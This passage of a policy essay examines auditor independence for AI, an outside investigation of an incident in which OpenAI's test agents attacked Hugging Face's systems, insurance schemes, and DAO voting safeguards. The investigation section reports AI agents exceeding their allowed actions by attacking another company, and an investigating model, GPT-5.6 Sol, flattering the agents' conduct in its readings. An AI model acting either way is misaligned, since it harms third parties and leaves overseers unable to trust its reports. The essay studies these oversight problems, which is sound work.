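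They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied a single rating agency. Its internal surveillance team judged securities built from bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

The usual defence of company-paid ratings is that an agency depends on its reputation. Suppose 200 clients each pay an agency $1 million a year because investors trust its judgement. If it inflates a rating to keep one client, it risks $200 million a year to protect $1 million. Cheating would then make financial sense only if the chance of losing every client were below 0.5%.

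The argument that reputation keeps auditors honest is reasonable when errors come to light quickly and the people who were misled can take their business elsewhere. It is much weaker when one client provides a large share of the auditor's income, or when errors take years to appear. It also depends on a reputation for honesty bringing in more work. In Gujarat, the auditors' customers were the plants they audited, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work.

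An AI auditor whose clients need a certificate to satisfy the law would be in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat. METR is in a better position because its donors presumably want honest findings and could stop giving if they lost confidence in it, but they can't give it access to a company's records.

### The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the AI safety group METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Greenblatt was working under contract to METR. The three set out the terms of the investigation in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

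OpenAI set the period the auditors could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides then agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had publicly called for outside investigators to look for such causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

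The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received about 1,300 complete records of agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run tests on the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They needed AI to read the records because many ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in the time available.

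GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading. It had also taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying and could make their conduct look better than it was. They noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught them. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) calls this a paradox, since investigating powerful AI may require relying on AI. Even an investigator with no financial ties to OpenAI would have had this problem if they had used the same model.

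The investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some details of how it had trained the main model. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted a cut in the text.

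They were unusually open about the pressure they felt. They wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. They said "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, critics thought the terms were far too restrictive. One reader objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Another wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because future access and free credits depend on OpenAI's goodwill. That reader praised the investigators, blamed OpenAI, and wanted a neutral body with the same access and editorial freedom as the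 US agency that investigates plane crashes.

Others in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI had twice given the investigators more time and data, and that even a limited outside report was much better than having only the company's own. Wijk and colleagues said the exercise set "an excellent precedent". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* noted that OpenAI didn't have to reveal so much.

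The report is some evidence against the harshest criticism. It showed that more agents had taken part than the public knew, and Platformer's columnist was more alarmed after reading it. An investigator mainly concerned with pleasing OpenAI would probably have written something milder. The narrow scope is a more serious problem, because even careful and honest answers to seven questions can miss problems that those questions don't cover.

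Readers may also give OpenAI more credit than the investigation justifies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the outsiders' work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. But the investigators didn't see the report before publication, and their agreement didn't cover checking its claims.

The free credits are less troubling than a fee of the same size, because nobody at METR could keep them or spend them on anything else. But an organisation that needs $400,000 of a company's product for six days of work can't easily investigate that company without its help. The company can also limit an investigation by providing less computing power, without refusing access or editing the report.

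### Would the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

The main proposals each deal with different kinds of influence.

| Remedy | Influence it reduces | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Choice of a lenient auditor, fear of losing a client | Control of access, free resources |
| Pooled fees | Direct payment, and free resources if the pool buys computing power | Choice of auditor, control of access |
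| Rights to see and publish evidence | Control of access and of the report's text | Choice of auditor, fear of losing a client |
| Public funding | Dependence on the company's money | Choice of auditor, control of access |
| Mandatory insurance | Rewards for underestimating insured losses | Choice of a lenient insurer |

Random assignment would help even if one auditor remained lenient. Suppose six developers each need one of three auditors, and one auditor is known to be lenient. If the developers can choose, all six may hire the lenient one. If auditors are assigned at random, the lenient one gets two developers on average and can't attract more by being lenient.

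But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants, while few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. An auditor with expertise in cyberattacks may also know little about biological weapons. With so few companies and auditors, the same people would deal with each other repeatedly, and an auditor might hope to work for a developer later.

Random assignment also requires a law that makes audits compulsory. Under a voluntary scheme like California's, a developer that was assigned a strict auditor could cancel the audit. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that filed no report risked closure, about three in ten plants in the study filed none in a typical year. Some of those plants had closed or said the rule didn't apply to them.

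A second team could repeat a random sample of an AI auditor's tests, as the engineers did with pollution readings. If cost is proportional to the work, repeating 20% of the Hugging Face analysis would use about $80,000 in credits. This would catch an auditor who skipped tests or misreported the results. It would be less useful for judging whether the auditor drew the right conclusion, because experts agree on how to measure particles in smoke but not on how to measure an AI model's safety.

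### Who should pay, and who decides what to publish?

Pooled fees, which Anthropic has proposed as one option, would make it harder for a developer to punish a critical auditor by withholding payment. But Duflo and colleagues warn that companies would still have a reason to shop for a favourable auditor if a central pool did not assign auditors at random. A developer could tell the pool which auditor it wanted, and that auditor would have a reason to please the developer. If developers ran the pool together, they could also withhold money from auditors they all found too strict.

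A pool could buy computing power at the normal price, so evaluators wouldn't need it as a gift from the company they were investigating. They would still need the company's cooperation. For example, OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit on its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which they said helped greatly.

The pool could instead pay for a competitor's model, or for one that anyone can download and run. This would also reduce the risk that the analysis shares the errors of the model under investigation. The developer might reasonably refuse to let a rival's software read its confidential records, but a downloadable model could run on computers that the developer controls.

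Public funding would work in much the same way. METR already earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, and the AI Security Institute is among its funders. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the credits that OpenAI supplied with the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. Unlike donors, governments can give investigators a legal right to evidence. But a government that wants its country's AI companies to win may not welcome a damaging report.

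Giving auditors publication rights would address the main complaint of critics of the Hugging Face investigation. A contract could let the developer remove only trade secrets and details that would help attackers, and an outside arbitrator could settle disagreements. A regulator could receive the full text. Current practice is much weaker. For its first report on risks inside AI companies, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published.

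Statements about redactions, like the one in the Hugging Face report, are an easy improvement because readers learn whether something important is missing. They don't learn what is missing, and they have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important.

Someone other than the developer also needs a say in what an audit examines, because even a completely independent auditor can miss the main danger if nobody asked about it. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

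### Could insurers do the job instead?

The essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring certifiers. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would lose its own money.

Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of damage and thinks a developer has a 1% chance of causing it each year. The insurer needs to charge at least $10 million a year to cover its expected losses. If it charges that much and the true chance is 3%, it loses $20 million a year on average. An auditor who makes the same mistake collects the fee and loses nothing unless somebody later blames the report.

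Insurers may also have a reason to reduce risks that their customers ignore. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours too, but its owner has little reason to pay for their safety. An insurer that covers the whole street has more reason to, because it would have to pay for fire damage to any of the houses.

If insurance were compulsory, insurers would also have more power than METR to demand access, because a developer that couldn't find an insurer would have to stop. METR can turn down an investigation if the terms are bad, but the company then carries on as before.

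Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. An insurer has no reason to prevent harm that the courts can't make its customer pay for, so the immunity in the first version of California's SB 813 would have left insurers with much less reason to check.

Even with strict liability, insurers have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and causes $50 billion of damage, its insurer pays only 2% of the total. The insurer would have good reason to prevent a $1 billion accident but no extra reason to prevent one fifty times as large, because it would pay the same amount for either.

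Rare losses also make it hard to tell a good insurer from a reckless one, as they do with private regulators. Managers who charged too little and asked few questions could look successful for most or all of their careers.

Competition between insurers could make this worse. A developer that must buy insurance will look for a low premium and few inspections, just as a plant in Gujarat looked for a cheap audit. An insurer has an advantage over an auditor because its own capital is at risk. But its managers may still take too much risk if they expect to leave before the first large claim. A government could set minimum standards for inspections, but officials would then need to judge the quality of safety checks themselves, which insurance was meant to avoid.

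Insurers may not be ready for the job either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and that another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box".

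These examples mostly concern the many businesses that use AI. The few companies that build the most advanced models should be easier to inspect, especially if the law requires them to cooperate. But with so few customers, one disaster could cost an insurer more than it had collected in premiums from all of them.

Catastrophe bonds could supply more money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes that investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay out and the investors would lose their money. Regulators could require every leading developer to maintain a minimum amount of this cover. Because the money would already be in the fund, an insurer's bankruptcy would matter less. Someone would still have to decide whether an event met the definition, and both sides would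 have a strong financial reason to influence that decision.

Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making each AI company partly responsible for catastrophic failures by its rivals, which might lead them to form mutual insurers like those of many large American law firms. Rivals understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer, and each would want to stop the others from taking risks it would have to help pay for. But they would be reluctant to share secrets, and might settle on safety standards that suited them all.

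Trout (2024) proposes that a government programme provide the insurance. Developers above a certain size would pay a compulsory fee for each training run, and some of the money would pay independent experts to model the risks and do safety research. Developers could not shop for a more lenient insurer. But Trout recommends basing the fee on the effective computing power used in training. If the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same to train models of the same size.

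## Which voting safeguards prevent capture, and what do they cost?

A regulator can protect an audit by not letting the audited company choose its auditor. A DAO can't choose its voters, because anyone with money can buy its tokens, so it has to limit what bought or borrowed votes can do. Most of these limits give power to somebody else, such as a council that can cancel a vote or an official who checks identities.

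The evidence comes mostly from individual incidents. Madhwal and colleagues compared the safeguards of nine large DAOs, but warn that such cases can't show how often safeguards fail. Successes are even harder to count, since an attacker who sees a strong defence may go elsewhere.

### Snapshots and quorums

A snapshot of voting power defeats flash loans, and it would also have stopped the attacker at Neutron, who added votes 12 minutes before voting ended. But the snapshot's timing matters. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum users, waits three days after a proposal appears before taking the snapshot, so that people can discuss the proposal and gather votes, according to Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) explains that Term Finance's software fixed voting power when the attacker created the proposal, so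 a depositor who converted shares into votes during the six days of voting could not have used them to defeat it.

Term Finance's quorum was no obstacle either, because it was a percentage of the few shares that people had converted. BlockSec recommends an absolute minimum instead. But a high minimum can prevent a DAO from making decisions, and its members may then lower it. In October 2026, Abracadabra, a project that issues a digital dollar, cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000. A contested plan to shut the project down then passed on the second vote, as Harrison (2026) reported in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*.

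Arbitrum's quorum rises and falls with the number of delegated votes. A change to the network's software needs half of them to vote in favour or abstain, with a minimum quorum of 150 million tokens and a maximum of 450 million. If a proposal reaches its quorum in the last two days, voting continues for two days from that point, so opponents have time to respond to late votes.

### Delays and locks

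A timelock helps only if somebody can cancel a proposal after it has passed. Nobody at Term Finance could, and BlockSec concludes that the delay "only postponed the outcome".

Staking locks seem to have a better record. Among the DAOs Pahari and colleagues studied, none with a staking requirement had suffered an attack by token purchase. In another study they cite, 10 of the 28 attacks on DAOs involved buying votes on the open market.

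This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only 15 of the 48 DAOs required staking to register to vote. If each of those 15 had a 5% chance of such an attack without any locks, there would still be a 46% chance that none was attacked. The attacker at Neutron, which was not in the study, staked the purchased tokens and still took control, because the money within reach was about 460 times what the tokens had cost.

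A lock makes buyers bear any fall in the token's price, so the most they can lose is what they paid. In the hypothetical DAO, the developer needs 20,000 tokens to defeat the veto, so it could lose at most about $20,400, while it stands to gain $5 million.

Locks also push honest holders towards intermediaries such as Convex, so a rule that keeps out short-term buyers can give one company a lasting majority of votes. A waiting period for withdrawals, which six of the DAOs used, should create less demand for intermediaries than a four-year lock. It usually lasts one or two weeks, long enough to stop someone from voting with tokens borrowed for a few days.

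### Time to leave

Lido, which stakes ether for its users, delays contested decisions so that users have time to withdraw. Holders of one token, LDO, vote in the DAO, while holders of another, stETH, own the deposited ether. Under dual governance, introduced in 2025, stETH holders who object to a decision can lock their tokens in a special account. Once the account holds 1% of all stETH, the decision has to wait at least five days, and the wait grows to as much as 45 days as more stETH is locked. If the account reaches 10% and the dispute continues, the DAO can't carry out its decisions until the objectors have had a chance to withdraw their ether.

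For every $10 billion of deposits, objectors need $100 million to start the longer delay and $1 billion to stop the DAO. Someone who buys LDO, or an exchange that holds a lot of it for customers, gains no control over depositors. But large depositors can also hold up a useful change, and an opponent could borrow stETH to do so.

Lido's design directly addresses the problem that voters may not bear the losses they cause. It works because depositors have something to withdraw. People harmed by an AI model would have nothing to withdraw, so they would need a representative with the power to delay a release.

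### Emergency councils

Arbitrum has an elected council of 12 members. If nine agree that there is a security emergency, they can change the network's software immediately, without a vote. They must publish a report afterwards. The constitution advises against electing more than three people linked to one organisation, because four could block any action.

In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, that a thief had taken from the project Kelp DAO. It acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*. An ordinary software change takes at least 42 days from the first poll, and the money would probably have been gone by then.

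The method alarmed some users more than the theft did. Arbitrum's report, *Security Council Emergency Action – 21/04/2026*, explains that the council installed a function that could act in another account holder's name, used it to move the thief's ether, and then removed it. In the replies, users thanked the council but asked what would stop it from doing the same in a less clear case, since it had published no criteria. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Elections 101* says the council "could upgrade the system arbitrarily". In May the council also had to fix a flaw in another safeguard, Arbitrum's own timelock, according to *Security Council Emergency Action – 24/05/2026*.

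CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's voting tokens after a theft from Binance in October. Those tokens equal about half the minimum quorum for a software change, so a council that can freeze assets can also take away votes.

ENS gave its council much less power. According to ENS (2026), the eight members can only cancel a proposal that has passed and is waiting out a two-day timelock, and five must agree. Their authority expires after two years unless the DAO extends it. But according to the 2024 proposal that created the first council, someone who took over the council's keys could cancel every proposal, including one to remove the council, until its term ended.

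Before that, ENS had a cruder defence, delegating 3.8 million of its own tokens to an account that could only vote against proposals, according to ENS DAO. This may explain why *Fairness in Token Delegation* found that a single delegate held more than half of ENS's delegated votes.

The ENS council proved weak against an insider. In June 2026 the founder, Nick Johnson, said he would delegate his tokens to himself to support moving day-to-day control of the treasury to a foundation. He had about 3.26 million, roughly half of all delegated votes. Council member Brantly Millegan said passing the plan mainly on the votes of Johnson's allies would be a "governance attack" and promised to prepare a veto, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*.

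The vote to renew the council, whose term was about to end, failed by 3.86 million tokens to 1.14 million (ENS DAO, *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, 2026). Without Johnson's tokens, it would have passed by about 1.14 million to 0.6 million.

Johnson said he supported the renewal but not that list of members. He then wrote the proposal that installed a new council, on which he sits, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* (2026). One of his sharper critics, Alex Netto, also won a seat. But voting power decided this election too, under the rules in katherine.eth's *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* (2026). In August the foundation plan passed with about 70% of the votes, giving the foundation administrative control of a $65 million endowment, according to The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment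 following tokenholder vote* (2026).

Whether this was capture is disputable. Johnson voted with his own tokens, and token holders can still remove the foundation's directors. But a council can do little to restrain the largest voter if it needs that voter's consent to stay in office. Arbitrum protects its council members somewhat better, because voters can remove one early only with five-sixths of the votes cast. But an ordinary majority with a high enough turnout can still abolish the whole council.

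### Help from an exchange

Protection can also come from outside a DAO. In August 2026, Binance's monitoring systems found a proposal that threatened a DAO's $1.2 million treasury, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* reported that Binance urged the project to gather votes against the proposal, and its members rejected it. Other exchanges suspended deposits of the project's token, which would have made it harder for an attacker to sell anything stolen.

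This account comes from Binance, which has not named the DAO. If it is accurate, the intervention was useful and cost the DAO nothing. But token holders didn't choose Binance as their protector, and it sometimes holds enough of its customers' tokens to sway a vote itself. Suspending deposits also wouldn't affect an AI developer, which would profit from releasing a model, not from selling stolen tokens.

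### A chamber without token votes

Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, added a second chamber called the Citizens' House, in which votes don't depend on tokens. Its citizens represented users, applications and connected blockchains, according to *Governance Update #11*. *Optimism Gov Summary* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, token delegates, citizens and the operators of those blockchains could each veto a software upgrade that would otherwise take effect automatically. If someone had bought enough tokens to control the first chamber, either of the other two groups could still have vetoed an upgrade.

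A second chamber gives power to whoever chooses its members. Optimism's *Governance in Season 8* called citizenship an experiment, and citizenship in one season did not guarantee it in the next. The chamber's veto also depended on someone honouring it. A token delegate, getty.gfxlabs.eth, complained in *Petition* that neither chamber could execute code and that both relied on the Optimism Foundation even to create proposals.

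Optimism has since paused the Citizens' House. A user who replied to *Governance Update #12* cited declining participation as one reason, and asked what would now keep token holders from gradually taking over. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to keep citizens involved than about whether they can resist a bought vote.

### Quadratic voting, identity checks and caps

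Under quadratic voting, casting n votes costs n² credits, so each additional vote costs more than the last. A person with one credit can cast one vote, and a person with 10,000 credits can cast 100 votes instead of 10,000.

The saving disappears if people can invent identities. Someone who splits the 100 votes among 100 invented identities pays one credit for each, or 100 credits in total. In general, casting N votes split evenly among k identities costs N²/k credits.

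In the invented DAO, quadratic voting would make it much easier for the developer to defeat the veto. Suppose each delegate owns the tokens they vote with, and the DAO counts the square root of each holding. The two delegates who support the veto, with 30,000 and 25,000 tokens, would have about 331 votes, and the three who oppose it would have about 322. The developer could defeat the veto with nine new accounts holding one token each, for about $9. The gap is narrow here because large holders on both sides lose most of their weight, but splitting tokens across accounts would make votes cheaper whatever the gap.

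Quadratic voting therefore needs proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different human being. Such checks may drive voters away, since the registration rate at Goldfinch is only 0.4%. But at Nexus Mutual, which checks people before they can hold its tokens, the rate is 72%. Two cases are too few to be sure, but people may accept a check more readily if they can't put it off. Nexus Mutual's requirement also excludes anyone who won't or can't identify themselves.

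Pahari and colleagues add that identified voters can face prosecution. That risk would deter an AI developer more than most locks do, because a fine could exceed the price of the tokens. But an identity check can't prove that voters make up their own minds, and the developer could still pay 100 real people for their votes.

Caps on voting power have the same weakness. If no account could cast more than 10,000 votes, the developer could divide its 20,000 tokens between two accounts. The cap could also change the result among honest voters. The two delegates who support the veto would have 20,000 votes and the three opponents 30,000, so a veto that should have passed would fail without any bribery.

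### Secret ballots

A secret ballot makes bribery harder because voters can't prove how they voted. In a design Buterin proposed in 2019, voters send encrypted votes to a coordinator and can secretly replace the key that makes their votes valid. They can show a buyer an encrypted vote, but the buyer can't tell whether it counted. Voters must trust the coordinator to keep their votes private, because it can see them, but it can't falsify the total. It must publish a mathematical proof that the count is correct.

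Secret ballots can greatly raise the price of bribery. In the earlier example, 200 people who would each lose $20 if the veto failed were willing to sell their votes for a little over $40 in total. If votes were secret, a seller could take the money and vote for the veto anyway. The developer would have to make payment conditional on the veto failing, and people would have a reason to vote against it only if the payment exceeded their $20 loss. The 200 votes would then cost more than $4,000 in total, which is still far less than a $5 million gain.

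A secret ballot doesn't stop someone from buying or borrowing the tokens themselves. It also hides delegates' votes from the people they represent. In the German Pirate Party, public voting may have been what kept powerful delegates from overruling the majority. A DAO could keep ordinary holders' votes secret and publish delegates' votes, though a briber would then know whom to approach. Hiding the running total could also keep holders from noticing an attack in time. The Moonwell attack failed after holders saw a hostile majority forming.

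### Splitting votes and drawing lots

Most DAOs make holders give all their votes to one delegate. In Pahari and colleagues' study, only 0x lets an account divide its votes among several delegates, and only there were delegated votes less concentrated than directly held ones. At Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes was 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. One favourable case is weak evidence, but the mechanism is simple. If all 30,000 votes held by the invented DAO's largest delegate came from one holder, and that holder divided them among six people instead, a briber would have to win over several people to get the same number.

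Pahari and colleagues want exchanges to use partial delegation to pass votes on to the customers who own the tokens. Most of those customers probably won't use the votes, and an investor could use partial delegation to look less powerful than it is.

Random selection makes it harder to buy a decision in advance, provided that the draw is among people and not tokens. Suppose the DAO draws 11 of 1,000 identified citizens to decide on a veto, and the developer has bribed 100 of the 1,000. The chance that bribed citizens form a majority of the panel is about 0.03%, rising to about 25% if the developer has bribed 400. But once the names are known, six bribes are enough, so the panel would have to decide quickly or stay anonymous until it had finished.

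Agostinelli, in *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles*, proposes a similar safeguard for a charity. Randomly chosen inspectors with verified identities would visit an animal shelter that had asked for $500,000, and the median of their estimates might limit the grant to $12,000, however many tokens the shelter's supporters held. One reader replied that this moves the bribery from voters to inspectors, and suggested that inspectors put up a deposit that they would lose for a false report. Agostinelli objected that a $10,000 deposit would exclude honest local volunteers and give the job back to the wealthy.

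### Should the DAO pause models or approve them?

The table matches the safeguards to four routes to control. "Delegation" means that a delegate misuses votes that others have given them.

| Safeguard | Purchase | Renting | Delegation | Insider control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Blocks late purchases | Blocks flash loans | No effect | No effect |
| Timelock with a council that can cancel | Works if the council spots it | Works if the council spots it | Works if the council spots it | Weak if insiders choose the council |
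| Staking lock | Adds a cost, up to the price of the tokens | Blocks loans shorter than the lock | Can concentrate votes in intermediaries | Little effect |
| Right to leave | Protects people with deposits | Protects people with deposits | Protects people with deposits | Protects people with deposits |
| Second chamber | Strong | Strong | Strong, if its members are separate | Depends on who selects members |
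| Quadratic voting or caps, with identity checks | Limits each buyer | Limits each borrower | Can limit large delegates | Limits large holders |
| Secret ballot | No effect | Deters paying for votes, but not borrowing | Hides misconduct if it covers delegates | Little effect |
| Partial delegation | No effect | No effect | Spreads votes | Little effect |
| Random selection | Strong | Strong | Strong | Depends on who runs the draw |

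Several of these safeguards would help the wrong side in the invented DAO. They are designed to stop a bad proposal from passing, but the developer wants a good proposal, the veto, to fail. A council like the one at ENS could cancel a veto only after it had passed, so it could not reverse a failed one. A timelock or a higher quorum would also help the developer.

The DAO could reverse this by requiring approval before each update. If opinions stayed the same, the update would get 55,000 votes against and 35,000 in favor. The developer would still need only a little over 20,000 more tokens, but the approval it bought would then wait in the queue, where a council could cancel it. If nobody voted, as in Term Finance's five veto votes, the update would not take effect.

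The council would need rules suited to a company that openly buys tokens on the market, which the written conditions at ENS don't clearly cover. Those conditions cover bribery, flash loans and undisclosed coordinated buying. The hypothetical DAO could bar developers from voting on their own models and enforce the ban with identity checks. Requiring approval also creates risks, because voter apathy could delay an urgent security fix and a rival could buy votes to keep a safe update off the market.

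A power to pause a model already in use calls for looser rules than a power to approve one, because a mistaken pause can usually be reversed, while a mistaken approval could cause harm that nobody can undo. Still, if the model earns $1 million a day, a needless week offline costs the developer $7 million, and some users may lose a service they depend on. A sensible rule would let a few people pause a model immediately for up to a week, and require a slower vote, with a second chamber or a random panel, to end the pause early or extend it. Without a limit on repeated pauses, a rival could bribe those few people to keep the model offline.

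Arbitrum's council froze the assets from the Binance theft without a vote, but returning them requires a DAO vote and then a delay of at least 18 days, according to CoinLab. The same council can rewrite the network's software. The people who can pause an AI model should not be able to change it or approve its release. Otherwise, someone who bribed them could get a dangerous model released as well as keep a safe one offline.
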